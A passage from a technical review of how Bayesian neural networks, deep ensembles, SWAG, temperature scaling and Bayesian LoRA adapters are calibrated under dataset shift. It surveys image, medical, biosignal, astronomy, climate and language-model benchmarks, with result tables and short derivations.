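Out of every 1,000 pixelated images, the Bayesian average gets about 560 wrong and the MAP network about 310. Even if each model's entropies separated right from wrong answers perfectly, a person would have to check about 560 images for the Bayesian average and 310 for MAP. The extra work might be worthwhile if MAP made many confident errors and the Bayesian average made few. But the small Bayesian network also had worse NLL and ECE than MAP on this corruption, so there is little sign of such a benefit.

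The defence is stronger for novel classes, where no answer can be right and more uncertainty does no harm. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble there. The defence also holds for a cow on sand, where the untested combination of features matters to the answer. Doubt is useful or not depending on whether the changed feature bears on the label, and a model can't learn this from training data in which the feature never varied. That knowledge has to come from the prior, but a Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight gives the edge of the picture as much importance as the digit.

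## Large benchmarks of calibration under shift

Full-batch HMC needs far too much computation for everyday use, so large benchmarks compare methods that need much less. Most of these benchmarks report accuracy, ECE and the Brier score. These measures can show that a method is overconfident on average, but not how many confident errors it makes.

### Four common methods

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits by a temperature $T$, usually the one that minimises NLL on held-out familiar data. Suppose a two-class network gives every familiar input a confidence of 0.95 but is right only 88% of the time. A temperature of 1.48 lowers the confidence to 0.88. If the network gives every shifted input a confidence of 0.90 but is right only 60% of the time, the same temperature lowers the confidence only to 0.82. Lowering it to 0.60 would take a temperature of 5.4, which nobody could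 have learned from the familiar data.

Monte Carlo dropout, which the original deep ensemble experiments used for comparison, averages several runs with random units switched off. Mean-field variational inference, which Raina and Schmah used, gives each weight an independent Gaussian. Because the noise in each weight is independent, the method can't single out the cow on sand as unfamiliar.

SWAG, short for "stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian", builds a Gaussian from the path that the weights take during training:

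1. Start from a trained network and continue training with a constant step size, which keeps the weights moving around a good solution.
2. Save the weights after each pass through the data.
3. Compute the average $\bar w$ of the saved weights and fit the Gaussian

$$q(w)=\mathcal N\Bigl(\bar w,\;\tfrac12\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low}}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

4. Draw weights from $q$ and average their predictions.

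The matrix $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ contains the variance of each weight across the saved copies, and $\Sigma_{\text{low}}$ records how the weights varied together in the most recent copies. The method called SWA omits the Gaussian and uses $\bar w$ as the weights of a single network. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) saved 100 copies for most of their networks.

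### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues compared single networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and ensembles of ten networks. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that need less compute because they apply only to the last layer. Their data included images, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online advertisements. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 corruptions at five strengths, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set.

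On rotated and translated MNIST digits, all the methods lost accuracy similarly, but their Brier scores differed widely. Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but under strong shift it had by far the best Brier score and was confidently wrong least often. On images of letters, most methods made confident predictions, while the predictions from variational inference had higher entropy. Under shift, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than nearly every method except the unmodified network.

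The ranking differed on larger images, where ensembles did best overall. The table gives quartiles of ECE across the corrupted test sets, so an upper quartile of 0.288 means that ECE was above 0.288 on a quarter of them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.164 |
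| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not reported |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage in ECE on CIFAR-10 comes from the harder corruptions. Dropout, temperature scaling and variational inference all had slightly lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile. Ensembles were also the most accurate method under shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit, though using up to 50 still helped a little.

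To test whether the ensemble won only because it had more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and the dropout network. Neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or strong shift. This seems to conflict with Abe and colleagues' finding that one wider network can match an ensemble of four. But doubling the filters gives about four times as many weights, while the ensemble has ten times as many, so the wider network may not have performed well enough on familiar images for a fair comparison.

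In the text experiment, a small recurrent network was trained on ten newsgroup topics and tested on ten other topics and on unrelated sentences. The other topics are called "shifted" in the paper, but they are novel classes because the network has no output for them. Only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on these topics. The last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than a single network, especially on the unrelated sentences.

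Ensembles also came first on a genomics task with ten known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. But when the test data mixed known and unknown bacteria, fewer than 65% of their answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### Real-world shifts and pretrained networks

Because blurring a photograph is an artificial kind of shift, Seligmann and colleagues used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts come from real applications. The tasks included recognising animals in pictures from cameras at new locations, identifying buildings in satellite images from later years, and rating product reviews by new writers. For five of the six tasks, they fine-tuned a pretrained network, meaning they continued its training on the new task.

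The benchmark also included an ensemble of each method, such as several separately trained SWAG models. On all three image classification tasks, every ensembled method was more accurate and better calibrated than any method without ensembling. The members started from the same pretrained weights, with only the last layers initialised differently, so ensembling can help even when the members' starting weights are not fully independent. Ensembles of SWAG or dropout models did only slightly better than ensembles of ordinary networks.

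The signed calibration error, which is negative for overconfidence and positive for underconfidence, makes the effect of averaging easier to interpret. Ensembles were almost always less overconfident than their members, but they tended to become underconfident where the members were fairly well calibrated. On the animal pictures, the last-layer Laplace approximation was the best calibrated of the methods without ensembling, and an ensemble of Laplace models was the most underconfident ensemble.

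The two text tasks used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Ensembles were no more accurate than their members on these tasks, and they improved calibration in only one case. Variational inference was the most accurate method on both tasks, but it was no better calibrated than a MAP network and was clearly more overconfident on the product reviews. SWAG was the least confident method on both tasks and was underconfident on the reviews.

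Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because their members started close together and reached the same solution. This can't be the whole explanation, since the image ensembles also started from shared weights and did improve. Short training doesn't explain it either, because the toxic-comment networks received 84,000 updates, close to the 97,000 for the animal-picture networks. The cause may lie in the tasks or in DistilBERT itself.

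They also measured how close each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 came to the stored HMC predictions. For each image, they used the total variation distance, which in its usual form is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

SWAG, dropout and a newer form of variational inference all came closer to HMC than a deep ensemble did, even without ensembling. This counts against Wilson and Izmailov's claim that ensembles are often the better approximation to the Bayesian average. But being closer to HMC doesn't mean that SWAG gives better answers, because HMC itself was less accurate than an ensemble on corrupted images, and a faithful approximation would reproduce that weakness. Critics have questioned whether these HMC samples represent the true posterior, since separate chains often disagreed.

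### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

An ensemble uses one point from each of several solutions, while SWAG or a Laplace approximation describes the region around one solution. Combining them seems an obvious improvement, and Jordahn and colleagues tested this by training 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and forming ensembles of up to 20. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film reviews and the properties of molecules.

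On familiar data, Bayesian methods helped small ensembles and usually harmed large ones. These are the results for CIFAR-100, where each cell gives NLL and then ECE:

| Members | Ordinary networks | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 / 0.066 | 0.960 / 0.020 | 0.997 / 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.885 / 0.019 | 0.863 / 0.037 | 0.884 / 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.799 / 0.034 | 0.802 / 0.063 | 0.813 / 0.064 |
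| 20 | 0.755 / 0.049 | 0.772 / 0.079 | 0.779 / 0.082 |

Calibration gets worse in the SWAG and Laplace columns as the ensemble grows, even though NLL improves. A short calculation explains why. The ensemble's confidence is the largest entry of the averaged probabilities, which can't exceed the average of the members' largest entries:

$$\max_k\bar p_k\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m}\max_k p_{m,k}$$

Signed calibration error is accuracy minus average confidence, so

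$$\mathrm{sECE}_{\text{ens}}\;\ge\;\frac1M\sum_m\mathrm{sECE}_m+\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ens}}-\overline{\mathrm{acc}}\bigr)$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the members' average accuracy. If the members are perfectly calibrated and averaging raises accuracy by five points, the ensemble is underconfident by at least 0.05. In the CIFAR-100 test, a single SWAG model had an accuracy of 74.4% and an ensemble of 20 had 79.4%. Even if the single model's ECE of 0.020 was entirely overconfidence, the ensemble's signed error must be at least 0.03, on the underconfident side.

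Jordahn and colleagues tuned each SWAG and Laplace model to do well alone, and suggest that tuning the ensemble members jointly might work better. In a test on the two CIFAR datasets, shrinking the Gaussians around each member almost always improved the likelihood. Other results also suggest the Gaussians contributed little. An ensemble of 20 SWA networks, which have no Gaussian, had an NLL of 0.754 on CIFAR-100, better than the SWAG ensemble's 0.772. Some of SWAG's advantage in small ensembles may therefore come from its better central point.

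Large ensembles of Bayesian networks were slightly better than large ordinary ensembles at detecting inputs from other datasets, such as house numbers and financial news, but the best Bayesian method varied between tasks. Jordahn and colleagues didn't test corrupted images, so their study doesn't show how well these ensembles are calibrated under that kind of covariate shift.

SWAG also needs a lot of memory. An ensemble of ten SWAG models with 100 saved copies each stores about 1,000 sets of weights, compared with ten for an ordinary ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues recommend ordinary ensembles when memory allows ten or more members, and a last-layer method when it doesn't.

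### Calibrating before or after averaging

Temperature scaling can be applied to each network in an ensemble before averaging, or to the averaged prediction. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared these options in a study of 420 models on eight tasks. The shifts included new hospital scanners, new camera locations and drawings in place of photographs. The study did not include Bayesian neural networks.

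Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever calibration method was used. Scaling each member before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted images, while scaling after averaging often gave lower ECE on familiar ones. The underconfidence just described probably explains this difference. If averaging leaves the ensemble underconfident on familiar images, a temperature fitted afterwards sharpens its predictions, including its wrong answers on shifted images.

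For single networks, adding unrelated images to the data used to fit the temperature helped most. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. With these extra images, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift. But for ensembles, the extra images often made calibration worse on both shifted and familiar data.

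Changing the training loss had a similar effect to adding textures. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully certain, with a penalty on low-entropy predictions. Without later scaling, this combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and about half the ECE of ordinary training on two of those seven. Once they applied scaling, no training loss was consistently better than the standard one.

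Many of these improvements under shift made calibration on familiar images worse. But fine-tuning large pretrained image models improved calibration in both settings, and ensembles of these models were the best calibrated overall. The DistilBERT ensembles had failed, but Roschewitz and colleagues drew their ensemble members at random from models with different pretraining, so the members were much less likely to reach the same solution.

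### A cheaper ensemble at the highest corruption level

Training several large networks is costly, so researchers have looked for ways to get an ensemble's uncertainty from one. BatchEnsemble trains a single shared weight matrix $W$ for each layer and gives member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's own weights are

$$W_i=W\circ(r_is_i^\top)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs needs 40,000 weights for four separate networks but only 10,800 for four BatchEnsemble members.

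*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with an ordinary ensemble of four, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. These are the results on CIFAR-10 images at the highest of the five corruption strengths. The paper's measure of disagreement is the same quantity as epistemic entropy.

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Predictive entropy | Epistemic entropy |
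|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 2.545 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, four runs | 57.8% | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.449 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble, four networks | 57.5% | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.593 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 54.7% | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.400 | 0.008 |

The deep ensemble was clearly the best on NLL and ECE, but it was still badly miscalibrated. Its accuracy was 57.5%, and if nearly all of its ECE came from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 78%. BatchEnsemble was little better than a single network, and its members' predictions hardly differed. In a separate test on MNIST, its members had almost identical weights and predictions.

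The deep ensemble's extra entropy may not all come from disagreement between its members. Subtracting epistemic from predictive entropy gives an average member entropy of 0.417, compared with 0.327 for the single network. These values should be close if the members were trained in the same way as the single network. Zamyatin and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

BatchEnsemble can represent only a tiny part of the weight settings available to separate networks. That alone doesn't explain the lack of disagreement between its members, because a small set of weights could still contain very different functions. Zamyatin and colleagues also note that BatchEnsemble's inventors reported stronger results with larger networks and much longer training. BatchEnsemble saved little training time because each member processed every image. Training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep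 ensemble and 15 for a single network.

### Why the rankings change

Much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in how overconfident the single network is before averaging. Averaging lowers confidence. At the highest corruption level on CIFAR-10, where a single network's ECE is above 0.3, almost any reduction in confidence is an improvement. On familiar images or under mild shift, the same reduction can make predictions underconfident, which would explain why ensembles had a slightly higher ECE than dropout on the easier corruptions. Ensembles will therefore tend to do better on benchmarks with many severe shifts or poorly calibrated single networks.

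Architecture matters partly because some methods are hard to train on large networks. Ovadia and colleagues used variational inference throughout their small MNIST network, but on CIFAR-10 they applied it to only one layer in each block, removed batch normalisation and changed the activation function. Their variational result on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from a different network as well as a different method. They couldn't get variational inference to work well on ImageNet or with the recurrent text network. Seligmann and colleagues had similar trouble with microscope images of cells, where most forms of variational inference were much less accurate than the other methods.

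When Seligmann and colleagues tested some of the methods on tissue scans from a new hospital, they found that batch normalisation, a routine network component, caused much of the loss in performance. They left this dataset out of their main comparison because a ranking on it might have reflected how each method interacted with batch normalisation more than how it handled the new hospital.

On the advertising data, the ranking of methods depended on the measure. The task was to predict whether a user would click, and Ovadia and colleagues created shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical features with random values. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout was better when more than 60% of the values were random. Dropout also had the best ECE, with an upper quartile of 0.116. The ensemble's 0.141 was slightly worse than a single network's 0.135. Temperature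 scaling made both measures worse.

The Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, resolution measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes, and uncertainty depends only on the labels. Ensembles had better reliability than the other methods over most of the range, even though their ECE was only average. The two measures can disagree because reliability squares the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, while ECE takes its absolute value.

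Suppose one model has a gap of 0.10 on every prediction, so its ECE is 0.10 and its reliability term is 0.01. A second model has no gap on 80% of its predictions and a gap of 0.40 on the rest, which gives it a lower ECE of 0.08 but a higher reliability term of 0.032. For someone worried about confident errors, the second model could well be more dangerous despite its lower ECE.

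## Tests on medical, scientific and language data

Most large benchmarks use photographs, and many create shift by damaging the images. Applied data contain changes that blur and noise filters can't produce. A new group of patients, for example, may differ from earlier patients in dozens of measurements at once. Tests on applied data also show whether results from photographs carry over to tables, sound recordings or text. But researchers usually run these tests on stored data, choose the shift themselves and know in advance which inputs have shifted. They don't observe a system in use, where shifts occur without notice and a doctor may ignore a warning.

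### Intensive-care patients

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained classifiers to predict from 48 hours of data whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. The MIMIC-III dataset had 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU had 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. About 13% of the stays ended in death. The methods included single networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and three kinds of ensemble. For comparison, they also tested two methods that only scored how unusual a patient's data were.

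The first test multiplied one randomly chosen feature at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The classifiers should have become less certain, but for most of them the AUROC for detecting the altered data fell far below 0.5 as the factor grew. This fits the theory of ReLU networks, whose confidence can tend to 1 even when only one input grows. If every member of an ensemble has learned that a high value of the feature means a high risk, they all become certain of the same answer.

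Variational inference and an "anchored" ensemble were exceptions. Anchoring pulls each member's weights towards its own randomly drawn values instead of towards 0, so the members keep different weights where the data don't determine them. The variational network's result is less impressive because it was a poor classifier, with an AUROC of 0.63 for predicting deaths on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network.

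In the second test, Ulmer and colleagues left one group of patients, such as people with epilepsy, out of the training data and checked whether the models were less certain about that group. Newborns were the only group about which the models were clearly less certain. Uncertainty hardly distinguished emergency admissions from other patients, although the models predicted deaths among them less well. An ordinary network's AUROC for deaths was 0.74 on emergency admissions when they were excluded from training, compared with 0.88 on elective admissions when those were excluded. Emergency admissions made up about 87% of the data, so excluding them left far fewer training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

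Entropy may be the wrong signal for some of these groups. When few patients die, it mostly reflects the predicted risk. A predicted risk of 2% gives an entropy of 0.10 nats, and 30% gives 0.61. Patients admitted for planned treatment are probably at lower risk than average. A model that correctly predicts this will be more certain about them than about other patients, even if its training data included no planned admissions.

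The third test used each dataset as unfamiliar data for models trained on the other. Most classifiers again failed to detect the shift, but an ordinary network's AUROC for predicting deaths was 0.87 in both directions, slightly higher than on its own test set. A model can therefore fail to detect a shift without making more errors, and the detection scores don't measure how many errors were confident.

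### Breathing sounds and heartbeats

Xia, Han and Mascolo (2022), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift*, altered recordings to imitate faults that occur in practice. They added random noise or television news, cut off the loudest peaks, removed segments and dropped samples, each at five strengths. The tasks were to detect COVID-19 from voice, breathing and coughs; abnormal breathing from lung sounds; and irregular heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs). They compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and an ensemble of ten networks.

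On lung sounds, entropy usually rose as accuracy fell. But an entropy threshold for separating altered recordings from originals was right less than 60% of the time, even with the ensemble or variational inference, compared with 50% for guessing. If the two sets of entropies formed bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 60% would put their centres only half a standard deviation apart. A clinic could not reliably flag a single altered recording, but it could notice such a change in the average over 100 independent recordings, because the standard error of that average would be a tenth of a standard deviation.

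Mild noise doesn't always cause an error, so a better test is whether accuracy recovers after the most uncertain inputs are referred to a doctor. Accuracy on the noisy recordings improved but stayed well below accuracy on unaltered recordings at the same threshold. Some wrong predictions therefore had entropy too low to trigger a referral.

The COVID-19 results were worse. Under one kind of alteration, entropy fell at every strength for most methods, and under another it fell at the highest strength. Random noise pushed every method except variational inference towards "negative", and television noise pushed answers towards "positive". The networks seem to have treated the noise as evidence for a class, much as the cow classifier treated sand as evidence for a camel. Ensembles did slightly better overall, but no method's uncertainty was reliable on all three tasks.

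Xia and colleagues also show an ECG with an abnormal rhythm that the variational network classified as normal after they added noise. The prediction's entropy fell from 1.09 to 0.98 nats, when it should have risen. But the maximum for three classes is 1.10 nats, so the prediction was still very uncertain, and a system with any sensible entropy threshold would have referred the ECG to a doctor.

### Radio galaxies

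Posterior sampling did better in a study by Mohan and Scaife (2024), *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification*. The network sorted radio images of galaxies into two types, those with jets brighter near the centre and those with jets brighter near the edges. It had only 584 training images and 232,444 weights, few enough to make HMC feasible. Sampling took 170 hours on two graphics processors, whereas variational inference took 40 minutes on one.

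The calibration error in the table compares predictive entropy with how often the predictions are wrong. "Augmentation" means training on randomly rotated copies of the images.

| Method | Error rate | Uncertainty calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, no augmentation | 6.2% | 12.7 |
| HMC, augmentation | 4.2% | 14.8 |
| Variational inference, augmentation | 3.9% | 12.8 |
| Laplace, last layer | 8.9% | 23.8 |
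| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.9% | 25.8 |
| Ensemble of ten | 7.7% | 24.4 |

HMC and variational inference had little more than half the calibration error of the other methods. But these figures come from a familiar test set of only 104 galaxies, on which the ensemble made about eight errors and HMC with augmentation about four. Mohan and Scaife also used all the predictions for the ensemble but only the central 64% of the predictive distribution for the other methods, so the comparison is not exact. The variational result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6.

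To test for shift, they used 117 galaxies from a newer telescope, which belong to the same two types, and 104 optical images of galaxies, which don't. They scored each image by its energy:

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Only HMC's energies clearly separated the new telescope's images from the familiar ones. Both HMC and variational inference separated the optical images, while the other methods' energies overlapped considerably.

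Two predictions can have the same confidence but different energies, though. Logits of 10 and 3 give the first class a probability of 0.999, and so do logits of −3 and −10, but the energies are about −10 and 3 respectively. The histograms of energy therefore show that HMC responded differently to unfamiliar galaxies, but not that its class probabilities became uncertain.

### Scans from another kind of machine

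Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024) plotted entropy in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*. Segmentation assigns a class to every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), for example to mark the boundary between a kidney and a tumour. They compared a MAP network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of 20 networks, and 20 samples from a method related to HMC that needs less computation. This sampler estimates gradients from small batches and periodically raises its step size to reach new regions of weight space.

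On blurred brain scans, the MAP network and the ensemble had low entropy, while dropout and the sampler had high entropy. Javanbakhat and colleagues call the first two confidently wrong. Their histograms can't fully support this, because each scan's value averages over correctly labelled organ voxels as well as mistakes. Blur also degraded the sampler's segmentations more than the others', so some of its extra uncertainty came with extra errors, as it did with HMC on corrupted photographs.

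The other two shifts gave opposite results. In one, the models segmented MRI scans after training on CT scans of the abdomen. In the other, Javanbakhat and colleagues blacked out rectangles in kidney scans.

| | CT to MRI, NLL | CT to MRI, ECE | Blacked-out areas, NLL | Blacked-out areas, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.72 | 0.064 | 0.19 | 0.041 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.57 | 0.058 | 0.14 | 0.029 |
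| Ensemble of 20 | 0.55 | 0.056 | 0.13 | 0.022 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.58 | 0.059 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

On images with blacked-out areas, the sampler was the most accurate method and by far the best calibrated. This may be partly because weights that the training data did not constrain do little harm when the pixels they multiply are 0. On the MRI scans, the ensemble did slightly better than the other methods. Performance dropped, but no method's predictions had high entropy. The MRI scans were the only natural shift in the study, so the synthetic tests overstated what sampling could detect.

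### El Niño in a warmer climate

Ensembles did better in a forecasting study, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025). El Niño is a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Ensembles of 100 networks predicted which of four classes, from La Niña to El Niño, the ocean would be in during each of the next 24 months. All the data came from simulations with one climate model because the shift under study was a future climate.

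McAfee and Barnes trained one ensemble on simulated data for 1850–1949, another on data up to 2024 and a third on data up to 2098. They tested all three on separate simulations that ran to 2098. They had subtracted the average warming, so the shift was largely a change in how much sea temperature, ocean heat and wind varied.

Like the classifiers in the other studies, the networks output class probabilities. But McAfee and Barnes measured disagreement by the variance of those probabilities, as Abe and colleagues did, instead of by epistemic entropy.

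From about 2040, the forecasts became worse and disagreement grew, most of all in the two ensembles that hadn't trained on the later climate. The benefit of ensembling grew too. The gain in Brier score had to grow, because it equals this measure of disagreement, but the gain in NLL also increased. In the study of graph networks, by contrast, ensembling still helped very little under shift.

For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the average member entropy fell slightly, so the individual networks became more certain as their forecasts got worse, but they also disagreed more. On photographs, Abe and colleagues had found that disagreement increased mainly because each network became less certain, which can't be the explanation here. Monitoring only predictive entropy might have missed this shift, because the fall in the members' own uncertainty can offset the rise in their disagreement.

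Disagreement was a poorer guide to which forecasts would fail. Forecasts that started from La Niña conditions deteriorated most, but disagreement rose by similar amounts for all four starting classes. Confident errors are also less of a danger in this task because long-range forecasts are uncertain from the start. On the familiar climate, the ensembles were right at least 35% of the time even two years ahead, compared with 25% for guessing. The study doesn't compare the ensembles with a Bayesian method, so it can't show whether posterior sampling would have given a stronger or weaker signal.

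### Adapters for language models

Retraining a large language model several times is usually too expensive, so ensembles and Bayesian methods often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r=8$, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

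An ensemble consists of several adapters trained from different random starts. A Bayesian version uses an approximate posterior over $A$ and $B$, such as a Laplace approximation. All the adapters share the same pretrained model, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

Fine-tuning can produce very confident errors even without a shift. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, report these results for ordinary adapters on familiar test questions:

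| Task | Accuracy before and after | NLL before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (choosing between two words) | 51.1% / 76.0% | 1.66 / 2.61 |
| SLAKE (questions about medical scans) | 78.9% / 89.2% | 0.78 / 0.98 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 50.2% / 51.3% | 1.75 / 4.76 |

Accuracy rose on all three tasks, but so did NLL. On Winogrande, a right answer has a probability of at least one half, so it adds at most 0.69 nats. The wrong answers, 24% of the total, must therefore average at least

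$$\frac{2.614-0.760\times0.693}{0.240}\approx8.7\text{ nats}$$

An average NLL of 8.7 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.0002 for the correct word. The adapter must have given many of its wrong answers a probability close to 1, although a few extreme errors could also have raised the average.

Bayesian adapters may not be necessary to reduce this overconfidence on familiar questions. Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling of one ordinary adapter was often competitive with recent Bayesian methods on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On Winogrande, the differences between methods shrank as the training set grew.

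In *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the adapter matrices come from a smaller random matrix whose distribution the method learns. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA. Lin and colleagues report that the method reduces ECE by up to 84% and NLL by up to 76%, and keeps accuracy competitive on familiar and shifted questions. These are the largest reductions across their experiments, so they don't describe the typical gain under shift.

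A model may still be fairly confident in a wrong answer after a 76% reduction in NLL. Suppose a two-choice model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.0001, which is an NLL of 9.2 nats. Reducing this by 76% raises the probability to 0.11, so the wrong answer still has a probability of 0.89 and the prediction has an entropy of 0.35 nats. Someone who accepts answers with entropy below 0.4 nats would accept this one before and after the improvement.

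*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) gives figures for larger shifts. One of the methods in its comparison is C-LoRA, an adapter designed to estimate uncertainty. With a language model of 8 billion weights fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, C-LoRA had these results:

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 86.9% | 0.065 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 85.5% | 0.056 |
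| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 81.6% | 0.071 |
| Chemistry | 45.6% | 0.265 |
| Physics | 40.4% | 0.303 |

Calibration stayed good under the small shifts but became poor under the large ones. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 80% on OpenBookQA and at most 72% on chemistry. Confidence therefore fell, but only about half as far as accuracy if nearly all the ECE came from overconfidence. An average of 72% could come from many moderately confident errors or from fewer, nearly certain ones, and these figures don't show which.
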